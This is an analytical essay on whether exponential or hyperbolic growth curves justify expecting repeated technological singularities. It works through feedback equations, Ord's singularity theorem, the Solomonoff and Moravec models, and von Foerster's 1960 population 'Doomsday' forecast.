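# Do exponential or hyperbolic growth curves justify expecting one singularity after another?

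## The claim, the growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology, especially artificial intelligence, advances so fast that human affairs no longer resemble anything before them. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the remark as an early example of an idea for which researchers have since built dozens of mathematical models.

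Much of the case for expecting a singularity rests on growth curves. Population, economic output and computing power have each grown for long periods at a steady or rising annual percentage rate. Some forecasters extend such a curve until it reaches a threshold, such as AI that can do all the work of AI research, and expect growth to accelerate abruptly there. Some also expect further abrupt accelerations, each sooner than the last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, comes close to this view. It suggests that "a series of transformative societal changes" may be a more accurate picture than a single transformative step. But it presents this as a possibility that nobody can rule out, and a series of social changes need not come at shrinking intervals.

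Fast growth, accelerating growth and repeated breaks in trend are different but easily confused. An economy that doubles every year is growing very fast by any historical standard, but its growth rate is constant. An economy that moved once from doubling every century to doubling every twenty years has accelerated, but that alone is no reason to expect it to accelerate again.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument for one singularity after another needs four premises:

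1. A curve, exponential or steeper, fits the past record of some quantity.
2. The quantity will go on following that curve, at least as far as some threshold.
3. Crossing the threshold causes a break in trend, after which growth is faster than the old curve would have made it.
4. Such breaks repeat: crossing one threshold makes a further crossing likely, and sooner. This is the repetition premise.

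Each of these can hold while the next one fails. For example, a curve that fits past growth may not fit later growth. Several researchers fitted a steeply accelerating curve to world population and reported a good match, but Sandberg notes that the population has not followed the curve since 1970.

A growth trend can also continue without a break. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every 18 months. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten estimates that it held for roughly fifty years, which makes 33 doublings, or around a ten-billion-fold gain. All of that enormous change followed a single exponential curve.

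*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a break that gives no reason to expect a second. Suppose AI systems took over AI research and made everything happen ten times faster, but changed nothing else about the course of progress. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord thinks this could be quite dangerous on its own.

The second and third premises are also in tension. A break in trend is a departure from the fitted curve, so the data behind the curve cannot by themselves support the break, though they may help to date the threshold. To justify expecting a break, the forecaster needs to identify a cause that was absent or weak during the fitted years. And if the fitted curve was already steeper than an exponential, the forecaster risks counting the same acceleration twice, once in the curve and again as the break.

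The case for taking superintelligence seriously doesn't have to start from growth curves. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reviews the long-run pattern of ever faster eras of growth. He grants that people have taken it to suggest another, faster era, but he puts little weight on it. The rest of the book takes the prospect of machines far beyond human intelligence very seriously, on other grounds.

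### Good's intelligence explosion

For AI, the usual reason to expect a break comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers mostly date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

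Good's passage describes a single step, but Ord points out that it implies repetition, with the first system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. The passage doesn't give a growth law, because Good did not specify how much better each machine would be than its designer or how long each round of design would take. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, each round of design takes a year, and every machine designs a better one. If every successor gains 10 points, ability grows along a straight line. If every successor gains 10 percent, it grows exponentially. If the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, ability approaches 120 but never reaches it.

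Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's passage and remarks that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably". Yudkowsky, who is one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, sets out three ways the same loop could go:

- In the "fizzle", returns to thinking are logarithmic. An AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and after that the number barely moves.
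- In the "combustion", AI enters the economy gradually and the growth rate climbs smoothly to a higher level.
- In the "explosion", a single system reinvests its gains in faster hardware and better algorithms, on timescales too short for new chip factories to matter.

Yudkowsky's comparison is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. So someone who knows how much a feedback loop grows per round may still be wrong about its speed by a factor of a thousand.

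The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity" for this event, added a strong claim about timing that Good had left out. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Vinge saw no reason why progress should not bring still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Sandberg comments that whether such a process runs to infinity or merely speeds up depends on the exact form of the equation. Vinge's claim also concerns successive machines within one loop. Each machine can be better than the last and arrive sooner while the whole chain follows one unchanging rule, so the chain need not contain even one break in trend.

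### Three kinds of curve

The basic shapes come from one equation and a small alteration to it. The equation is

dA/dt = kA^(1+B)

where A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the speed at which it is growing at a given moment, k is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is kA^B, and that makes the role of B easier to see. When B is 0, A^B equals 1 whatever the size of A, so the growth rate stays at k for ever. This is exponential growth. When B is above 0, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the result is hyperbolic growth. When B is below 0, the growth rate falls as A rises. Growth then continues without limit but more slowly than any exponential; with B at −½, for instance, A grows roughly as the square of time.

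With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, every version initially grows at 10 percent a year.

With B = 0, the solution is A = e^(0.1t). Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 years.

With B = 1 the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.1A², whose solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). A reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75, so the doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last because the growth rate is now proportional to A, so it is 20 percent a year at A = 2 and 40 percent at A = 4. The doubling times 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … add up to 10 years, and at year 10 the denominator reaches zero and A goes to infinity. That date is a finite-time singularity. A doesn't reach 1,000 until less than four days before year 10. The exponential takes 69 years to reach 1,000.

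In general, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1/(kB) years. For B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and A reaches infinity at year 20. For B = 0.1, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long, and A reaches infinity at year 100. Within this family of equations, A reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above 0, however small. Ord shows that some equations outside this family produce super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises without bound, but never reach infinity at any finite date.

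Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* describes a self-improving AI as a classic positive feedback loop and says that such loops produce exponentials, not singularities. In the equation, that is true in one case, B = 0, but with B = 1 the loop is still a positive feedback loop and does produce a singularity. The word "feedback" doesn't specify the value of B, and neither does Good's passage.

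The small alteration is to multiply the growth rate in the exponential equation by (1 − A/ceiling). Growth then slows as A nears the ceiling, which gives logistic growth, the S-curve. Sandberg offers one reason why knowledge might grow this way: if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, the remaining ones get harder to find as people discover more of them. If the ceiling is 100 and A starts at 1, the added factor reduces initial growth by only 1 percent. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101, offsets this, so the logistic curve also starts at 10 percent a year.

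| Year | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 0.1) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 9.31 | – |
| 40 | 36.5 | 54.6 | 165 | – |
| 60 | 81.2 | 403 | 9,537 | – |

After one year, nobody could tell the four curves apart. The steep hyperbola stands out by year 5, but the other three are still within about 6 percent of one another at year 10. The logistic and the exponential differ by less than 1 percent at that point, even though only the logistic has a ceiling. An analyst with ten years of data and a measurement error of a few percent could fit any of the three well, but the forecasts for year 60 would range from 81 to more than 9,000.

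Ord describes the available measurements of AI systems' intelligence as rough and noisy, and argues that no measurement over a finite stretch can settle whether a process will run to infinity without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. Hyperbolic growth can also turn into an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions will typically reduce growth rates in finite natural systems long before any singularity.

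Plotting the data on a logarithmic scale helps a little to tell the curves apart. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains that an exponential is a straight line on this scale and a super-exponential bends upwards, whereas both shoot off the top of an ordinary graph. But it also points out that a change from one exponential to a faster one bends upwards for as long as the change lasts. An upward bend in the data could therefore be part of a hyperbola, which is a smooth curve with no breaks, or a single break between two steady growth rates, with no more to follow. The two look alike over a short enough window, and neither involves repeated breaks, which is a difficulty for the four premises.

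### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is the midpoint of an S-curve, when growth starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term. On the logistic curve in the table, this midpoint falls at about year 45. Three meanings matter for the argument from growth curves.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is **an infinity in an equation**, such as the one at year 10 in the worked example. Sandberg writes that few, if any, people find infinite progress in finite time plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it will happen. People in the field typically believe that the equation may fit well for a while but will stop fitting before the predicted date of the singularity.

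In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean **a jump to a much faster, but still finite, growth rate**. He counts both the farming and industrial revolutions as singularities.

One meaning of "singularity" is a point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, describes a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The idea is that people cannot foresee what minds much cleverer than their own will do.

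None of the three meanings implies either of the others. The curve A = 1/(1 − 0.1t) is perfectly predictable at every moment before year 10. A jump from 3 percent growth to 30 percent would be huge, but economists could still model it. A single very strange machine might make prediction impossible without changing growth much.

A forecaster might fit a hyperbola to some record of progress and find that it goes to infinity in thirty years. Since nothing real can be infinite, the forecaster reads that date as the year when growth jumps to a new, faster rate. But nothing in the equation corresponds to a jump, because its form stays the same right up to the infinity. The forecaster then adds that life after the singularity is beyond human foresight, which is Vinge's thesis and has nothing to do with the fit. Finally, the forecaster predicts that more singularities will follow. Because the forecaster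 uses the word "singularity" at every step, the original data can seem to support this conclusion, when they bear on the first step at most.

Critics can also confuse the meanings of "singularity". Sandberg complains that some people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the subject as unphysical. Felten is more careful in a post for Princeton CITP, considering only the literal singularity, which would require doubling times to shrink to zero. Felten finds no theoretical basis for expecting one and leaves the other senses for later. Even so, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human output and population have grown super-exponentially over the long run. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether there is room for growth of 10 or 100 percent a year, since most people would call that a singularity.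 The two hardly disagree about the literal singularity, but showing that doubling times never reach zero does not answer Christiano's question about much faster growth.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly distinguished three schools: one that extrapolates smooth accelerating trends, one that follows Vinge on unpredictability, and one that follows Good on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argued that the three support one another in their mild forms but tend to contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts Vinge's school by treating that future as predictable, and Good's by assuming that progress would keep its old pace even with smarter minds. Yudkowsky later also distinguished the intelligence explosion from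 a general economic speed-up, since copies of ordinary human minds running on computers might double the economy every few months without being smarter than a person.

The word is still used loosely. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now commonly say "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even one with no mathematical singularity in it. This does little harm when a forecast concerns a single event, but it matters a good deal when someone forecasts several singularities. Once an equation has gone to infinity, there is no later period of growth in which a second infinity could sensibly occur. And anyone who holds that prediction fails at the first singularity cannot consistently predict the next. Only jumps in the growth rate can follow one another in a series, so the repetition premise has to be defended as a claim about such jumps, and a well-fitting hyperbola is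 not evidence for that claim.

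## When feedback produces a finite-time singularity, and what the equation says afterwards

In the equation dA/dt = kA^(1+B), A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever the feedback exponent B is above 0. In this model, a singularity follows even if doubling the ability of AI systems only slightly more than doubles the speed of AI progress. Ord argues that much of the apparent ease of reaching a singularity comes from the choice of equation. Modellers like this one because its single adjustable exponent covers everything from slowing to explosive growth, but real feedback may follow some other rule. Real feedback also comes in steps, because someone has to finish building one AI system before it can help build the next.

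### The blow-up condition

Ord starts from a more general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f is any rule that gives the speed of growth from the level already reached, and kA^(1+B) is one example. To find out when A reaches a given level, add up travel times. A mile at 50 miles an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour, and in the same way a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years when A is growing at f(A) a year. The time from a starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

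t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A has a finite-time singularity at t*. If it is infinite, A may still pass every level eventually, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord calls the requirement of a finite integral the blow-up condition. It assumes that f(A) stays above zero as A increases, since otherwise A would stop growing.

For f(A) = 0.1A² and a start at 1, the integral is 10, which matches the singularity at year 10 in the earlier worked example. For f(A) = 0.1A, the time to reach a level A is 10 × ln A years. Each doubling adds another 6.9 years, so the total time has no limit and the exponential never reaches infinity.

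Mathematicians call this test the Osgood criterion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply it to AI capability, I. If I always grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, then it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)), where I(0) is the starting level. With a = 0.1, p = 2 and I(0) = 1, the bound is again year 10. They also propose controls, such as caps on electrical power, that would slow growth enough to make the integral infinite and so rule out a singularity.

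The condition applies to the whole course of growth, so slow growth at one level doesn't prevent a singularity if growth is fast enough at higher levels. Small fluctuations in f usually don't affect whether one occurs.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Within the family kA^(1+B), every super-exponential rule also meets the blow-up condition, so it is tempting to treat the two as the same thing. Ord's counterexample is

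dA/dt = A log A

When f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which has no upper limit. But log A rises so slowly that the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A), also grows without limit. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential that is finite at every date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had solved a close relative of this equation years before, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He takes the growth rate to be 1 + log x, with x starting at 1, and again gets a double exponential. Scaled to start at 10 percent a year, like the curves in the earlier table, it reaches 5.6 at year 10, about 595 at year 20, about 2 × 10²³ at year 40 and nearly 10¹⁷⁵ at year 60. The hyperbola with B = 0.1 reaches infinity at year 100, but it is still below 10,000 at year 60 and only at 10²⁰ at year 99, when the double exponential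 has more than 8,000 digits. The hyperbola overtakes it a tiny fraction of a second before year 100.

So a control that only made the Osgood integral infinite could still permit a curve that is, in practice, worse than some singularities. Jafari and colleagues also describe stricter controls that hold capability below a fixed level.

Moravec found that squaring the factor 1 + log x brings the singularity back, and at the 10 percent pace the singularity comes at year 10. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential with no singularity, and a further factor of log(log(log A)) gives a quadruple exponential. But raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

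Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time, and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. But recent models of AI research mostly use power laws, in which the difference tends to disappear. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states that sustained acceleration and a finite-time singularity have exactly the same condition in the paper's model. That result holds for the functions in the model, not for feedback in general.

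It is unclear whether anything real would follow A log A. Among power laws, even plain exponential growth requires B to be exactly 0, and A log A seems to require a still more precise condition. Ord suggests that it could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books did much to popularize the singularity, used a similar argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He preferred A log A because it avoids a mathematical singularity, and he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

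That doubt about infinity is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the double exponential, which would also outgrow any finite world, just later. Ord concedes that in smooth equations the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that growth could leave it if ideas became modestly harder to find. The zone is much wider when feedback comes in steps.

### Feedback that comes in steps

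A microphone too close to a loudspeaker picks up the loudspeaker's sound and feeds it back, which produces a howl. If the microphone is 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord uses this example to show why engineers can usually ignore the steps and use a smooth equation. In AI research, however, the steps can last months or years.

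If f(A) = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, the smooth equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the feedback instead acts once a year, adding A² to A at the end of each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is doubly exponential, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many steps have happened by then, and each added a finite amount. The same holds for any other f, however steep, as long as the steps keep a fixed length.

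Only shorter steps can change this. Ord calls the length of the nth trip round the loop the generation time, Tₙ, as in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His Singularity Theorem states that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, have a finite sum.
- The gains in A, one from each trip, have an infinite sum.

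The proof has three cases. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and finitely many gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds some fixed level, even after infinitely many trips. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many trips fit in before a fixed date and carry A past every level.

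For feedback to produce a singularity in finite time, the generation times must have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting it. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the first 83 take five years and the first 12,367 take ten, and the total grows without limit. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total is two years.

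Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, which leads to odd results in two of Ord's examples. Both start with A at 1. In the first, every trip multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and is above 10⁶¹⁹ after 25 months, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth trip adds just 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. A is only about 70 after half a century, but it has a singularity shortly after year 100. Someone who asked only whether there will be a singularity would worry about the second process, even though the first reaches enormous values much sooner.

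A smooth equation doesn't distinguish between growth that steepens because gains get bigger and growth that steepens because they come faster. In a model with discrete generations, bigger gains alone never produce a singularity, but one can occur even with constant gains if generation times shrink fast enough.

Forecasters usually track doubling time, which can mislead them here. The doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in one trip round the loop. In the yearly example above, where A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, the doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then about 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. It never reaches zero, because each trip still takes a year, but a forecaster who saw those five figures might well extrapolate to a date when it does. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation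 times, particularly for the main stages of training.

### Solomonoff's machines, with and without a floor

The best-known toy model of an accelerating loop goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In Ord's retelling, AI systems take over the work of keeping Moore's law going. Each doubling of computer speed makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite at year 4.

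At the end of each doubling, these machines lie exactly on the hyperbola A = 4/(4 − t), which has B = 1. The model meets the conditions of Ord's theorem because the generation times have a finite sum and the gains don't. But this is only because it allows doublings to shrink to a day, then an hour, then a millionth of a second.

Suppose nobody can design, build and install a new generation of machines in less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. It ends at month 47.5, so at month 48, the date of the supposed singularity, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth.

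| Shortest possible generation time | Speed at month 48 (start = 1) | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | – |
| 1 day | 2,048 | about 10¹¹³ |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 |

All five versions are identical for the first three years. After that, the floor makes an enormous difference, but no one can infer its level from data collected before it takes effect. A floor of one day removes the infinity but gives a figure for month 60 that is hardly more believable, so the model would also need a ceiling on speed.

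The neat series of halvings isn't in the original article. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, instead has a fixed yearly budget that buys computers, which join the human computer scientists. Let c be the size of the combined community, with the human part counted as 1. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years when c is 1, and proportionally faster when c is larger. Together these assumptions give

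dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

where R is the yearly budget, measured by how much of a human-sized community it would buy each year at the starting price. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is close to a hyperbola with B = 1. Solomonoff puts the infinity at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. So cutting the budget to a hundredth delays it less than fivefold.

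Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He remarked that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are breaking down, and for the middle case he claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years was very likely. His main worry was whether the cost of computing would keep falling, since the decline had so far depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow the ones already in sight.

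In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how much of Moore's law the argument needs. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is V = −1/t, with the singularity at t = 0. But Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. The weaker link V = W gives only exponential growth, but to his surprise, V = W² still produces a singularity.

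The same refinement applies when growth happens in discrete steps. Suppose design time falls in proportion to machine speed. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, generation times follow the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., whose sum is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, the sum is finite. Ord places the threshold just above n × log n × log(log n) × .... Moore's law could therefore slow considerably without removing the singularity from the model, but any fixed minimum generation time would remove it.

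Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that matter for AI take very different lengths of time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and controls how it proceeds takes seconds. A model that keeps rewriting that software may improve it quickly for a while, but the gains will probably run out if the model itself stays the same.

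If each trip still improves A by a fixed percentage once generation time has reached its floor, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- Phase 0: humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI does more and more of the work and generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate climbs, so the curve has a super-exponential shape.
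- Phase 2: generation time can't fall any further. A grows exponentially again, at a much faster rate.
- Phase 3: A approaches a ceiling and levels off, and the fast exponential turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve.

This sequence contains one acceleration followed by two slowdowns. Phase 1 might look like the early part of a hyperbola to anyone living through it, and the move from phase 0 to phase 2 would count as the kind of jump in the growth rate that Hanson calls a singularity. The next change in trend is downwards, so no second jump follows.

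These phases describe what an explosion might look like if one happened. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, because rising complexity or fundamental limits may make progress level off. He still considers an explosion credible.

### No second singularity

An exponential has no special points. Moving along the curve by a fixed number of years has the same effect as multiplying A by a constant, so the stretch from 1 to 100 has the same shape as the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000,000. On an ordinary graph, the place where the curve seems to shoot upwards depends on where the graph ends. For 10 percent growth, the last 23 years always account for nine-tenths of the final height, whether the graph stops in 1950 or 2050. Kevin Kelly argues in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay in The Technium, that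 for anything that grows exponentially, the apparent rise to infinity is always "just about now".

Exponential growth isn't a sign of anything unusual either. In his Princeton CITP post, Felten points out that it is very common in nature and society, and that even his bank balance grows this way, doubling about every 70 years. So any break at full automation would have to come from AI research itself.

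In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) tells Kelly that "singularity" was never meant to refer to a point of infinity. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but high enough to make it hard for outsiders to see past. This is a fair reply to the objection that his forecast needs an infinite quantity. But an exponential doesn't contain a horizon either, so Kurzweil has to choose the level at which foresight fails and defend that choice on other grounds.

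A hyperbola has one special date, the singularity, but no special level. With B = 1 and the singularity at year 10, A is 1 when ten years remain and 2 when five years remain. If we then measure A in units twice as large and time in units half as long, the rest of the curve is the same as the whole curve from the beginning. So a hyperbola, too, marks no threshold such as full automation. Of the basic shapes, only the logistic curve has special levels, namely its ceiling and the halfway point at which growth begins to slow.

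After the special date, the formula for the hyperbola stops making sense. For B = 1, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t) gives −10 at year 11 and −1 at year 20, then keeps rising towards zero. No population or computer speed can be negative. For B = 0.5, the formula gives positive numbers, but they fall from 400 at year 21 to 1 at year 40. The original equation requires A to rise whenever it is positive, so these values don't satisfy it. For B = 0.4, the formula involves the square root of a negative number.

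The equation determines what happens next from the present value of A, and at the date of the singularity A has no value. Describing what comes afterwards requires a new starting level and probably a new rule, and the old curve provides neither.

Moravec's notes contain an apparent counterexample. Suppose computer speed V is the square of knowledge W, and humans and computers both add to knowledge, so that dW/dt = V + 1. The solution is W = tan(t), which, as Moravec remarks, "has lots of singularities". Starting from W = 0 at time 0, the first comes at about 1.57 and the later ones at 4.71, 7.85 and so on. But at each singularity knowledge drops from plus infinity to minus infinity before it starts growing again. After the first, computer speed falls from infinity to zero at time 3.14 and then rises again. The solution that began at time 0 ends at 1.57, and the later branches are separate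 solutions with the same formula. Even if they counted, they would not support ever shorter waits, since the first singularity takes 1.57 units of time to arrive and each later one takes 3.14.

Neither an exponential nor a hyperbola contains a second singularity, so any reason to expect one must come from elsewhere, such as a historical record of repeated jumps in growth or a mechanism by which one feedback loop sets off another.

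The hyperbola contains repeated accelerations at ever shorter intervals, which a proponent might cite in support of the premise. With B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever A does, so if each doubling counts as a break, there are infinitely many breaks before year 10. This is a real prediction, and it is as close as a growth curve comes to supporting the premise. But the dates of the breaks are arbitrary, because the proponent could as easily have counted triplings. And as with Vinge's successive machines, one unchanging rule produces all the breaks, so if the rule fails at year 8, none of the later breaks will occur.

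Proponents also have a good case that a hyperbola can be useful even though nothing real becomes infinite. Ord compares it with the exponential, which is very useful for modelling the start of many processes that later level off. A hyperbola may fail sooner than an exponential, but it may cover a larger range of capability first. In the B = 1 example, A has grown 120-fold if the rule holds until a month before the singularity, and about 3,650-fold if it holds until the last day. A model that correctly predicted a 120-fold rise, and explained why it was so quick, would be a success whatever happened in the final month. Physicists often treat singularities similarly, as signs of where a model must break down and something it left out must take over.

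I think that reply succeeds against anyone who rejects hyperbolic models out of hand. But it doesn't support the repetition premise, which is about the period after the first model has failed.

### What a stretch of data can establish

Even a single singularity is hard to confirm in advance. The usual test is to measure the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which is the percentage rise in dA/dt for each one percent rise in A. If dA/dt = kA^(1+B), this elasticity is 1 + B at every level of A, so one measurement above 1 would confirm a singularity. Without that assumption, as Ord warns, returns over a finite range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out, because the blow-up condition depends on every level of A up to infinity.

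An elasticity measured over one range of A doesn't establish whether A will become infinite, because the elasticity may change above that range. Suppose researchers measure an elasticity of 2 while A rises from 1 to 1,000, and the data fit a hyperbola perfectly. If the elasticity is exactly 1 above 1,000, growth from then on is exponential and A never becomes infinite. Now suppose the elasticity is 0.9 as A rises from 1 to 1,000. Annual growth slows from 10 percent to 5 percent over a century, and an analyst would expect it to keep slowing. But if the elasticity is 1.1 above 1,000, A becomes infinite about two hundred years after passing 1,000.

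Rising growth rates are not enough to produce a singularity either. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. On a power-law model, this growth would be hyperbolic. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows more than a trillionfold in two years but remains finite at every date.

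Ord still treats a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. But he would also want to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink.

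## Testing the hyperbola on population and world output

The longest-running test of a hyperbolic forecast concerned world population and ended on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal Science, that the population would approach infinity on that day, but it was about 8.3 billion.

The forecast deserves to be taken seriously because the growth rate of the human population had been rising for thousands of years. Economists have a good explanation for this rise, and it also explains why the rise ended.

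### An infinite population by 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from the standard account of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. They argued that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A population whose members are linked strongly enough plays against nature as if it were a single player, and a larger coalition may play better. If so, the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

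To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the singularity, which they put at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent B of about 1.01, so this is almost exactly the B = 1 hyperbola. The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent.

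The extrapolation reaches only 4 percent beyond the last observation in years, which is why the article presents it as modest, but population on the fitted curve doubles infinitely many times in those remaining 69 years. It doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ, when the curve gives about 95 million people, and 1958, when it gives 2.7 billion. The curve also fails when extended backwards, since it puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues admitted this and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

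The physicist Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to warn that any accelerating population is heading for trouble. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that he had trained as a magician and never broke character. Von Foerster defended the article against its critics in Science, and once sent the editor a withering reply to a letter that itself turned out to be a joke.

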